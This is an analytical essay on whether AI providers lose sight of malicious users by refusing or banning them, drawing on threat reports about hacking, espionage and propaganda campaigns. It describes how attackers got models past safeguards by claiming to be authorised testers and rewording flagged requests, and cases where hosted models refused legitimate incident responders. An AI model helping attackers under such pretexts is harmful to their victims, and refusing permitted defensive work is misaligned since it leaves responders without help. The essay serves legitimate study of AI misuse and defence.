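# Does refusing malicious users cost defenders the visibility needed to detect them?

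## The argument that refusal costs visibility

Criminals, spies and fraudsters use AI models, and the companies that run the models try to stop them, mostly by refusing harmful requests and closing accounts. Some people in computer security think this makes attacks harder to detect, because an attacker whom one company shuts out can switch to a model that nobody monitors, and defenders then lose the chance to spot the attack beforehand. Others answer that a company should deny attackers its help when it can. Much of the dispute is about facts, such as how much companies learn from attackers, where attackers go next, and what anyone can see of them afterwards. Part of it is about whether it is right to help someone do harm in order to watch them.

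*Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young hacker in Addis Ababa who used two AI models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. He had little skill and his prompts were often vague, but Claude supplied the missing steps. It researched exposed services, wrote code to exploit them and harvested the data. He told the models that he was carrying out an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he toned down the wording and repeated that he had permission, and the model answered.

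Suppose one of those ten flags had reached an investigator at Anthropic or OpenAI. The company could have declined the request and done nothing more, closed the account, kept it open and watched it, or given the user's details to the police. It could also have kept helping him, hoping to learn whom he meant to attack next.

Both companies are providers, meaning they run a model on their own servers and can record how people use it. In a refusal, the model or a separate filter declines one request, and the account stays open. A ban closes the account. Visibility is what defenders can observe of a malicious user's identity, plans, methods and targets. The defenders include the provider's investigators, security firms, police, governments and the organisations under attack.

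### What a provider can record

By default, OpenAI logs what developers send to its models and what the models return, along with the verdicts of its classifiers (automated systems that check text for signs of misuse). It keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it or where it needs them to protect its services or a third party from harm. On Anthropic's consumer service, a deleted chat is normally cleared from the company's servers within 30 days. But according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps chats that its systems flag as violations for up to two years, and the safety scores for up to seven. A company can therefore still have a record of a request long after its model refused it.

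Storage matters because single requests often look harmless. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will get through. Espionage and extortion campaigns also show up only when classifiers can analyze many requests together. Anthropic therefore began requiring 30 days' storage for its most capable models in June 2026, even for business customers who had previously used its services on the condition that it stored nothing.

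Zero data retention is one of several conditions that limit what a provider can see. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a scheme in which automated checks run across a customer's related requests, but OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar arrangement, which stores the records in the customer's own cloud account and sends warnings to the customer. Anthropic also mentions that some misuse involves stolen business credentials. The customer's security team might notice an attacker who got in that way without anyone at Anthropic finding out.

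The developer of an open-weight model may have no record of how people use it. The developer publishes the weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall such a model after release and that users can more easily remove its safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that there is generally no way to monitor its use centrally. When someone runs the model on a private machine, the prompts and answers never reach the developer, so no log exists unless the user keeps one. A company that rents out an open-weight model on its own servers can still keep logs.

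### The four premises

Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. Providers learn valuable things from malicious use of their models.
2. Refusing or banning malicious users makes them leave.
3. Defenders can no longer see those who have left.
4. What defenders lose in this way outweighs the harm that refusal prevents.

Supporting the first premise requires cases in which a provider's records led to a useful result, such as a warning to a victim or an arrest, that defenders would not otherwise have achieved in time. Logs alone do not establish this. The Addis Ababa hacker ran more than a thousand sessions through two providers, but the security firm OALABS Research identified him from a copy of his files on a machine he had hijacked, where he had also been editing his résumé.

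Testing the second premise would require knowing what share of refused or banned users give up, reword the request, open another account or move to another model. It would also require a comparison with attackers who were never refused, since people also switch models for cost and privacy. Displacement, in which a malicious user carries on by another route after a refusal or ban, is hard to measure because the provider can no longer see the users who leave. Claims that it happens are easier to find than measurements. Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, says that state hackers moved to private models after providers banned them, but it names no case.

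The third premise is that the traces attackers leave elsewhere, such as in the victim's network, malware, criminal markets and financial transactions, can't replace a provider's logs. Evidence for it would have to show that defenders relying on these sources miss activity the logs would have revealed, or detect it too late.

The fourth requires estimates of both the extra harm a user could do with the model's help, known as uplift, and the harm defenders would have prevented with the information they lost. The answer may well differ between a romance scam and a biological weapon, because a provider can learn from a run of failed interventions against scams but cannot risk even one failure against a biological weapon.

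The second and third premises can also be partly true, and their effects multiply. If refusal drives away half of all malicious users, and defenders can still see half of what those users do elsewhere, defenders lose a quarter of their original visibility. Someone could accept that figure and still favor refusal.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

The argument came to prominence during a quarrel over the US government's treatment of Anthropic. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, with classifiers that passed requests about hacking to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Three days later, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for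 all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

While the models were offline, security researchers were looking at GLM-5.2, a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), it rivalled Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at carrying out long tasks by itself and cost roughly half as much to run.

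Joshua Saxe, who has had a long career in cybersecurity, connected the two events in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He argued that before GLM-5.2, an attacker who wanted a first-rate model had to use a hosted one. Even if he got past the account checks and refusals, the provider's logs could later expose his methods, goals and targets. Saxe compared this to hiding in a panopticon, and thought the risk had helped to deter attackers. GLM-5.2 removed that risk because an attacker could retrain it to agree to anything and run it on eight of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips "in a warehouse somewhere". Meanwhile, the government had shut down a model that a dedicated team monitored around the clock.

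Saxe's version fits the second premise less well than it first appears to. In his account the logs keep attackers away, and refusals are a nuisance that they can get around. If so, a provider that stopped refusing would still lose its most careful malicious users, because it would still be keeping records. His remedy is also a different one. He wants defenders to get the best models quickly, and accepts that attackers will sometimes reach them too. (His earlier post, *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, opposes the withdrawal on the separate ground that open access helps defenders more than attackers.)

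The fullest statement of the argument is Resilient Cyber's *Cybersecurity's Friendly Fire Problem*, a newsletter essay that builds on Saxe's. It first argues that when a company forbids a useful tool, employees keep using it through personal accounts, where the security team cannot see them. It cites figures showing that by early 2024, 74% of workplace ChatGPT use ran through accounts outside the company's control. The essay concludes that restrictive controls "do not eliminate usage, they eliminate visibility", and it applies the same rule to attackers and AI models.

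The comparison between employees and attackers is weaker than it looks. An employer mostly wants the employee's work done, and preferably done safely, so bringing the tool back under supervision serves them both. Defenders have no such shared interest with an attacker, whose work they don't want done at all. The employee is also avoiding a ban and would probably accept some monitoring in return for permission, while an attacker has good reason to avoid the monitoring itself.

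The withdrawal was also a poor test of whether refusal costs visibility. Resilient Cyber writes that by banning Mythos "we removed our own ability to watch them use it", but Mythos 5 had been open only to trusted partners, and Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), its other models stayed available, so an attacker who was using Opus 4.8 on June 11 could still use it, under the same monitoring, on June 13. Because the order took a product away from everyone, it is weak evidence of what happens when a provider refuses or bans one malicious user and keeps serving the rest.

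The essay's main example is a Chinese state espionage campaign that Anthropic found on its own service in September 2025. Anthropic identified roughly 30 targets, banned the accounts, warned the victims and worked with the authorities. The case is good support for the first premise but an awkward example for the second, because Anthropic did ban the spies, after learning a great deal about them. It supports investigating before closing an account, which is a narrower proposal than tolerating the user.

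The two writers disagree on the third premise. Resilient Cyber says that if the same campaign had run on a private model, "We would not even know it happened." Saxe's earlier post says that many intrusions go unobserved, but that it is hard to stay on a victim's network and achieve anything without sometimes being seen. Saxe's claim is more plausible, at least for hacking, because an intruder has to access someone else's computers whichever model he uses. Resilient Cyber also concedes that lower costs, control over data and the freedom to modify a model would draw users to open-weight models whatever the government did. Anyone who blames refusals for that shift has to separate out those causes first.

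### The case for refusing

The simplest argument for refusal is that it withholds help. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it argued that the safeguards had to be broad because a model this strong could give attackers help they could not find elsewhere, such as through a search engine. In the company's tests, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks, though the tests did not include attempts to evade the classifiers. An attacker who gets nothing from Fable and falls back on a weaker model works more slowly or less well, which prevents harm whether or not anyone is watching him.

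Refusing can also help a provider detect malicious users. Anthropic doubts that anyone can block every jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model past its safeguards. It aims to make jailbreaks so slow and costly that it can detect them before attackers use them at scale. An attacker who has to try hundreds of wordings leaves hundreds of log entries, and a persistent pattern of refused requests is a reason to investigate an account. Models rarely refused the Addis Ababa hacker, so the providers got only ten such signals in a thousand sessions.

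The moral objection does not depend on any of these measurements. Suppose a provider realises that a user is preparing to lock a hospital's computers for ransom, and answers his questions to find out which hospital. The provider has then contributed to the attack. If its investigators are slow, or the user leaves once he has what he needs, the patients suffer for a risk they never agreed to take. Someone who holds this view can accept the first three premises and still refuse, because they believe that gaining information does not justify knowingly helping with an attack. The objection does allow a provider to watch the user without helping him, by declining the request and keeping the account open.

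How much visibility refusal loses depends a good deal on how far the best hosted model is ahead of the alternatives. A refused attacker has reason to keep trying on the service that records his attempts if its model is far better than the others, but he can easily leave if the lead is small. The lead was small for the bypass that set off the June withdrawal. Anthropic found that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. The visibility argument is therefore strongest for requests that a free model could answer about as well, but those are also the requests for which a secretive attacker has least need of a hosted model, even one whose provider would not refuse him.

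Uren draws the broader conclusion from the same trend that ordinary hacking no longer requires the leading models and that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". He thinks governments should therefore focus on securing systems. If he is right, each open-weight release makes both refusal and observation by providers less important.

### When refusals hit the defenders

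A separate complaint, often made alongside this one, is that safeguards also block defenders' own requests. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the company's staff tried to use commercial hosted models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the team ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. Fortune (2026) later identified the refusing models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face added that the incident was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

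Cisco Talos uses the term "safety penalty" for the time security staff lose when a model mistakenly refuses them. A provider can reduce this penalty by vetting security teams and giving them a less restricted model, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The visibility argument is about refusing users who are in fact malicious, so it would still apply if a provider eliminated every mistaken refusal.

After the refusals, the Hugging Face team moved to an open-weight model on private machines, where no provider could see what it was doing, as attackers would under the second premise. But hosting such models is Hugging Face's business. Cisco Talos points out that most organisations could not have switched at such short notice, and the same may be true of many attackers.

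## What AI companies learn from malicious users

The first premise is that providers learn valuable things from malicious use. The public evidence for this comes mostly from threat reports, in which a provider or a security firm describes malicious activity it has found. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, propaganda, state surveillance, weapons software and virus research. Anthropic gives most of the groups behind them a code beginning with GTG, for "Generative Threat Group".

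### Plans and paperwork

Some spies and propagandists now use AI models for their office work. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator ran daily propaganda through a radio station and made it look like the work of local journalists. Claude drafted staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. It also helped score the journalists' articles and recommended whom to dismiss. Regular listeners might have guessed the station's politics, but they would never have seen the contracts.

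Similar documents appear in other cases. An operator whom Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates gave Claude a file of standing instructions describing a campaign to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide and naming senior officials as the intended readers of the work. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to write briefings that openly described a purchasing scheme as a way around European trade controls. Police would usually need a search warrant or an informant to get documents like these.

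An AI company may also see signs of malicious activity early. Anthropic points out that a social network usually notices an influence operation (a covert attempt to sway public opinion) after the posts are circulating, while an AI company may see it when someone is still choosing targets and writing the material. The same applies to weapons. Governments and United Nations panels have mostly pieced together secret programmes from recovered hardware and public sources, but Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Within hours of test-firing a rocket, the group asked Claude why the test had gone wrong.

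Even an early disruption can come months after an operation begins. Anthropic says it stopped a French advertising agency's network of about 70 fake news sites before the network could build a real audience. By then the sites had published at least 8,913 articles. They were already running near-identical stories on September 11, 2025, at least eleven weeks before the earliest disruption in the report. Another user, a former editor at the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova, spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president ahead of the September 28, 2025 election. Anthropic banned the user no earlier than December, too late to help voters in that election.

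### Where the view ends

Anthropic writes of influence operations, "Our visibility into these operations ends once it's live." After a user posts the model's text elsewhere, the company depends on public reporting and information from other platforms. One person in rural Bangladesh used Claude to produce at least 1,500 fake headlines for livestreams, and Anthropic could not identify all the channels that carried them. It matched some of the Russian state media output to published posts, one of which had about 2,000 views, but could not tell how much of their work the outlets had done with Claude.

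The Emirati case shows how uncertain the outcome can be. In its list of trends, Anthropic mentions ghost-written testimony delivered in a live session of the UN Human Rights Council, but in its account of the case, it says it cannot confirm that any of the testimony reached its intended audience.

When an attacker uses a model to run commands on a victim's computers, the provider can follow the attack as it happens, for as long as the attacker keeps using that model. But a user who only wants help writing software can run it elsewhere, where the provider can't see it. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform runs on the service's own machines with a local model, so Anthropic could see the design work but not the dossiers the platform produces.

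A provider can sometimes read a user's whole plan and still not know its purpose. In May 2026 Anthropic investigated a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The work was to take place at a military research institute. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

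### GTG-20006 and the hotel networks

Anthropic links GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. It found that the group had planned to attack, scouted or attacked more than 20 organisations. Most were in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. The group had automated much of its work with AI, from setting up phishing sites to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Its AI agents also tested its malware against security products and altered it until the products no longer recognised it.

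Some of what Anthropic learned would be hard to get any other way. The group stole the software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart with Claude, so Anthropic could tell that the group had recovered the product's parts list, its suppliers and details of another product that the maker had not yet announced. A company that discovers a theft on its own network may learn which files were stolen, but it seldom learns what the thief worked out from them.

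The timing is much less clear. Anthropic does not disclose what first drew its attention to GTG-20006, when that happened, how long the group had been using Claude, or when Anthropic closed the accounts. Microsoft (2026) traces the AI-supported operations of what appears to be the same group back to February 2026, and its attacks through hotel Wi-Fi to early May. When Microsoft published a warning on July 31, it described the intrusions as ongoing, so the group had worked with AI for at least five months by then. The group may have used Claude for all or only part of that time, since Microsoft thanks both Anthropic and OpenAI for their help without explaining what either contributed.

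The hotel attacks allow a rare comparison between what an AI provider saw and what others saw. The security firm ReliaQuest disclosed the attacks on July 23, seven weeks before Anthropic did. According to The Record's *Russian hackers hijack hotel Wi-Fi networks to spy on travelers, Microsoft says*, ReliaQuest thought the methods resembled those of APT28, a hacking group run by Russian military intelligence, and that the main targets were corporate travellers. Microsoft instead blamed Midnight Blizzard. It was still investigating how the attackers had got into the Wi-Fi networks, but suspected a shared supplier because many of the networks used similar equipment.

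In September Anthropic filled in both gaps. The attackers had used compromised administrator credentials to break into at least three companies that operate guest Wi-Fi for hotels. They then combined hotel guest records with data from guests' devices to identify people connected with Ukraine, such as officials and drone manufacturers. If these details came from Claude's logs, they are good evidence for the first premise, because hotels could use them to decide which suppliers to check and Ukrainian officials could learn that they were targets. However, Anthropic had six more weeks than Microsoft and could read Microsoft's findings, and Microsoft may have known more than it published. ReliaQuest's disclosure also shows that people outside the AI companies could find the campaign, even if they misjudged who was behind it.

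It is also unclear who benefited from the information. Anthropic says that in each hacking case it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", but for GTG-20006 it does not name any ministry, drone maker or Wi-Fi company that it warned. In another set of cases, involving suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, it says it contacted victims as well as governments and industry partners.

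### GTG-10007 and the students in Changsha

GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese-speaking operators who probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. Anthropic identified two of them as undergraduates in computer and communication engineering. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The group targeted roughly 50 organisations, including schools, retailers, hospitals and government agencies. It took a large amount of student data from an education company, got into a retailer's live systems, and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

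The group's main project was searching for unknown flaws in security products, and AI agents continued the search while their owners were away. The group found several flaws in a major product that detects intruders and confirmed them in its own laboratory. A separate search of network equipment found more than a dozen possible flaws in one month.

That month is the only clue to how long the operation lasted. Anthropic calls the operation "sustained" but does not say when it began, when or how the company found the group, or when it banned the accounts. The company also added monitoring to catch related accounts.

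The unknown flaws are probably the most useful thing Anthropic could have learned here. If it told the manufacturer, the manufacturer could repair the product for every customer, including many that GTG-10007 had never thought of attacking. Anthropic does not say whether it did, and it does not name any of the 50 or so organisations as having received a warning. The case therefore shows that a provider can learn a great deal about a group, including its members' job interviews, but not whether this made anyone safer.

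Even the description of the targets is unclear. Anthropic writes that the group did hands-on work only against victims in China, but also says the group took citizens' records from the Southeast Asian agency. Automated agents may have taken those records. Anthropic calls the whole operation espionage and says some of the collected material matched state intelligence priorities, but it does not name a client.

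### The campaign disclosed in November 2025

The timeline is clearer for the Chinese state campaign that Resilient Cyber uses as its main example. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a ten-day investigation, beginning in mid-September 2025, in which the company's staff banned accounts as they identified them. Staff confirmed successful intrusions at a handful of the roughly 30 targets.

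The ten days started at detection, so they exclude however long the spies had already been using Claude. Anthropic was closing accounts throughout, not just observing them. It seems to have learned the extent of the campaign partly from existing records and partly from accounts it had not found at first. This case doesn't show how much it would have gained by leaving every account open.

This case comes closest to meeting the test for the first premise, because Anthropic found the activity itself and then told people who could act on it. For the organisations the spies had already broken into, a warning would at least have prompted a search for the intruder. For the other two dozen or so, the warning may have come in time to prevent a break-in, or the attacks may have failed anyway. To settle this, someone would have to ask the targets whether they had noticed anything before Anthropic contacted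 them.

Fortune (2025) adds that the attackers posed as a legitimate security company carrying out defensive tests. This deception got them Claude's help and left a false explanation of their activity in the logs. A provider that searched those logs for stated bad intentions would find none, so it has to judge from the targets and the pattern of activity.

### Tips from outside

A provider's investigation sometimes begins with information from outside its own logs. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page on the team's methods, lists detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources as the ways the team finds suspicious activity. The Central African radio case began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. A case of fake grassroots posts in Kenya began with a tip from OpenAI, which had seen banned users returning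 to its service.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a larger example, in which North Korean workers used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies under false pretences. Anthropic found many of the accounts through public reporting, and then more through private exchanges with other investigators.

In these cases Anthropic already held relevant records but had not recognised their importance, or at least had not acted on them, before it received the tips. The records contained details that the outsiders lacked. The North Korean workers, for instance, seemed unable to perform basic technical tasks or write professional messages without AI, which an employer could test for in an interview. The usefulness of the logs partly supports the premise, but it is weakened by the possibility that Anthropic would never have looked in the right place without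 people who were watching the users elsewhere.

### What 832 banned accounts add

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It aimed to find out what malicious users typically want from a model, which individual cases can't show. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, chose these from all the accounts banned in that period because their records were detailed enough to analyse.

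They summarised each account's activity, identified the methods the user had asked about or used, and matched these to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. This gave them 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques. About 69% of the users wanted help developing tools, mostly malware. Only 54 users (6.5%) had the model help them move between machines inside a victim's network. Providers therefore see a lot of preparation, which is consistent with Anthropic's argument about early sight. But for many of these accounts, the provider presumably sees the user develop a tool and never learns where they deployed it.

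Guru and colleagues also gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100. It adds together points for how threatening the user appeared, how much the model contributed to the harm they asked for, and how much damage the activity did or could have done. They added the parts rather than multiplying them so that an account with working malware and no known victim would still score above zero. They say the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

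The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers think attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but they concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. Their view has some support, because requests connected with finding user accounts inside a network became more common, as did automated data theft, while requests to develop tools became rarer.

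There are two more reasons to be careful with it. The score includes the model's contribution, so a user who made the same requests in both halves of the year could have scored higher in the second only because Claude had improved. Also, a selection of well-documented banned accounts can show only how those accounts changed, so it can't establish Guru and colleagues' claim that the number of attackers using AI is growing.

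Their more useful finding may be that moving through a victim's network was a much better sign of a high-risk user than technical skill or the number of techniques used. Skill and number of techniques correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score, at 0.28 and 0.27. The 54 users who moved through a network with the model's help had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all users, though some of that gap may exist because the score counts impact. A single victim could not work this out, because it sees only the attackers who target its own network. Verizon included some of the results in its 2026 report on data breaches, so in this case the knowledge did reach other defenders.

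### If the model had refused

Anthropic learned so much in most of these cases because Claude was helping the users. The strength of the visibility argument depends on how much of this Anthropic would have missed if Claude had refused.

Anthropic would still have had everything a user sent before the first refusal, which can be a lot. The Emirati operator's instruction file was part of the setup for hundreds of sessions, so it probably reached Claude before it had answered anything. An extortionist in Anthropic's August 2025 report supplied a similar file, with preferred methods and a false claim to be an authorised tester. The chikungunya inquiry began with a request that a filter had blocked.

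If Claude had refused these groups, Anthropic would not have the record of what they did later. The list of GTG-20006's targets came from planning, scouting and live attacks, and a group turned away at its first request might have revealed one target or none. The Yemeni group returned after its failed test because Claude had been helping with the guidance software. Anthropic also would not have learned of the flaws GTG-10007 found, unless the group had found them with another tool and then mentioned them to Claude.

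But part of the later record describes harm that Claude helped to cause. The extortionist used Claude to break into networks, choose which data to steal and calculate ransoms, and may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Knowing who the victims were makes it possible to warn them, but they would not have needed warning if a refusal had stopped the attacks. If the extortionist had switched to another tool, the victims would still have been harmed and Anthropic would have known less. Anthropic thought such attacks would be harder and slower to carry out by hand, which suggests that a refusal would have spared at least some of the victims.

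A bird flu case from the September 2026 report seems to support the visibility argument better. A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weakest models over several weeks while planning work on how the virus adapts to mammals. Anthropic judged that the help was limited and mainly clerical, covering data analysis and study design. It also learned that an active laboratory programme existed and that the group probably had the virus itself. If that judgement is right, the company learned a lot while providing fairly little uplift. It did not plan this, though, and a company may not be able to do the same reliably with a hacker, who may need only one working answer.

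The 832-account study has a related problem. The researchers needed detailed records, and an account whose first few requests all fail leaves a short one. Their sample therefore probably overrepresents users whom Claude had helped for some time, which makes it a poor guide to what Anthropic knows about people it refuses.

### Reading threat reports with caution

Anthropic says that it chose the most notable and novel cases for September and that they are not typical misuse. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that the company gave no overall figures for the misuse it detects, so we can't tell whether one in ten malicious accounts yields something defenders can use, or one in ten thousand. That rate matters a great deal to anyone who wants to keep such accounts open for what they might reveal.

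Users who were never caught don't appear in these reports. Those who do may be unusually careless, like the Iranian propagandists who hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers but repeatedly told Claude where they worked. Anthropic says that users who openly state malicious intent are often unsophisticated, and that more capable users make their requests look harmless. GTG-20006 is an important exception because it left a detailed record despite being linked to a major intelligence service.

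Another difficulty is that users' claims in the logs may be false. A Turkish company's election-manipulation platform for Malaysia displayed view counts in the millions, but the figures came from its own software and Anthropic could not verify them. The developers of a Russian drone swarm claimed defence ministry funding, which Anthropic could not verify either. Hackers who had broken into an energy company said they could control the chargers in customers' homes. People who sell hacking or propaganda have reason to exaggerate, and almost any malicious user has some reason to lie to a model with safeguards.

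The companies have a stake in what they report. Anthropic ends its section on biology by arguing for data retention and for restricting the most capable biology models to vetted users, and its cases support both policies. It also accuses several of its Chinese competitors of copying Claude. A company is likely to publish cases in which its records proved valuable and its investigators did well, though this doesn't make the findings false.

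The claim that operations were "disrupted" is especially doubtful. In the section on weapons, Anthropic defines the word as banning every account it could link to a user, "which shut down the whole operation". But it also reports that the Yemeni group had already built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude, and that the banned developers of the platform behind the chikungunya application returned within days. These admissions are among the more credible parts of the report because the company had no obvious reason to invent them.

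Publishing also has drawbacks for a provider. Martin quotes David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, as warning that news coverage would focus on what Claude had done without mentioning that "the only reason we know" is Anthropic's own investigation. Agranovich added that companies will stop making such disclosures if nobody rewards or requires them. His first claim is too strong for the hotel attacks, which ReliaQuest and Microsoft had already made public, but it is probably right for the radio station's staff contracts and the Yemeni group's questions about its failed rocket. Outsiders have little way of checking Anthropic's account of those two cases because only Anthropic has the logs.

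## What refusing and banning each do to observation

A provider can learn more about a user after refusing a request than after banning the account. Whatever the user types after a refusal goes into the same record, whereas nothing more arrives from a banned account. Resilient Cyber's remark that restrictive controls eliminate visibility applies to both, but much more to bans.

### Four responses to one request

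Suppose a user asks a model to write an email that would trick a hospital's staff into giving up their passwords. If the model writes it, the provider has the request and the model's reply, and often more, because the user may ask for a second version, name the hospital, or paste in a nurse's answer to the email. Complying gives the provider a fuller record than any other response would, but it also helps the user commit fraud.

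If the model refuses and the account stays open, the provider still has the request and the user's registration details. Those details can be useful on their own. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes someone in a Chinese-language hacking group who registered for ChatGPT with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. The provider can also see whether the user rewords the request, drops it or asks for something else. It misses anything that would have emerged only if the model had helped, such as the nurse's answer.

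After an immediate ban, the provider keeps its old records and can search them for related accounts. It learns the user's next step only if the user comes back and somebody recognises them.

In a delayed ban, the provider knows that an account is malicious but leaves it open for a time, usually to find accomplices or victims. The provider gets a fuller record if the model keeps helping during that time. If the model keeps refusing, the user sees nothing unusual, and the only difference from an ordinary refusal is that an investigator is now reading the conversations.

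Models refuse automatically, and a big provider's staff can't read every refusal. A logged request gives defenders no visibility until something prompts a person or another program to look at it.

### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) contains the most detailed public description of a user who stayed after a refusal. It describes one ChatGPT account that OpenAI links to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement.

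In mid-October 2025 this user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister later that month. Takaichi had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. Under the draft plan, operators would post and amplify negative comments about her and attack her stance on immigration, partly by using fake email accounts to send Japanese politicians complaints in the names of foreign residents. They would also stir up anger about the cost of living, accuse her of far-right leanings, turn attention to American tariffs, and spread cheerful descriptions of life in Inner Mongolia.

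The model refused, and the user went quiet until the end of October, when they asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, by then under way. The report covered all but one of the six earlier topics, Inner Mongolia. It added that the operation had approached Japanese influencers for support and launched a set of hashtags, including one meaning "right-wing symbiont".

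The hashtag gave OpenAI's investigators something to search for, and they found it on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv from late October, next to memes that accused Takaichi of far-right connections and complained about the effect of US tariffs on Japanese farming. None of this material appeared to come from OpenAI's models. The most popular meme on Pixiv had only 108 views, and no video on a YouTube channel that used the hashtag had more than four. According to the user, the platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days.

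The same user had ChatGPT edit periodic reports on "cyber special operations", the user's name for a much larger programme of harassment and propaganda aimed at critics of the Chinese Communist Party in China and abroad. The reports mentioned 300 operators in the user's province and similar teams in others, thousands of social media accounts, and more than 100 tactics. Some of the work took place offline. According to one report, operators posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements had broken the law. According to another, they forged US county court documents and sent them to a social media platform to try to get content taken down. The user also wrote that teams in the province had experimented with Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, on their own machines, where OpenAI could not have seen what they did.

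OpenAI could confirm parts of this. The user described a website called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall" that published dissidents' personal information, and OpenAI had exposed a site with that logo in 2024. The user also described a fake obituary for the dissident Jie Lijian, and Voice of America had reported one in 2023. OpenAI could not confirm the use of local models or much of the offline activity. Someone writing a status report for superiors has a reason to inflate it, but this user also recorded that fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms had drawn over 300 shares or comments.

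OpenAI could still observe the user after the refusal, which is evidence against the premise that refused users leave. The operation also went ahead, which is a reason to expect less from refusals, at least against a state agency with staff and other tools. The refusal may still have hurt the campaign. The original hashtag was in awkward Japanese, and in November what seem to be the same operators switched to a more idiomatic version. If it had not refused, ChatGPT would probably have caught the mistake in October, but this is a guess, and with four views per video the mistake can't have mattered much.

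### How far one case goes

OpenAI does not say when it first noticed this user or closed the account, so we can't tell whether the refusal drew anyone's attention or whether an investigator was already reading the logs when the status report arrived. The Takaichi report came after the refusal, but OpenAI gives no dates for most of the others. Some of what it learned about the larger programme may therefore have already been in the logs, where it would have remained even if OpenAI had banned the user in mid-October.

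OpenAI's published cases also have a selection problem, since a user who leaves because of a refusal never sends a status report or becomes a case study. The published cases would look the same even if OpenAI had a hundred such users for every one like this.

A supporter of the visibility argument could add that ChatGPT refused to help with the planning but did edit the reports, which gave the user a reason to come back. If it had also refused to edit the reports, the user might have taken them to one of the local models, and OpenAI would have seen a draft plan without learning that anyone had carried it out. I think this reading is fair in that it fits everything OpenAI published, and it limits the conclusions the case can support.

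The editing did little for the operation beyond improving the user's reports to superiors, whereas a good plan might have helped it reach people. A provider might therefore get much of the visibility while giving attackers little help, if it refuses work that makes an attack more effective but still does the clerical work around it. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this on purpose, and polishing reports on the harassment of dissidents still helps the operation.

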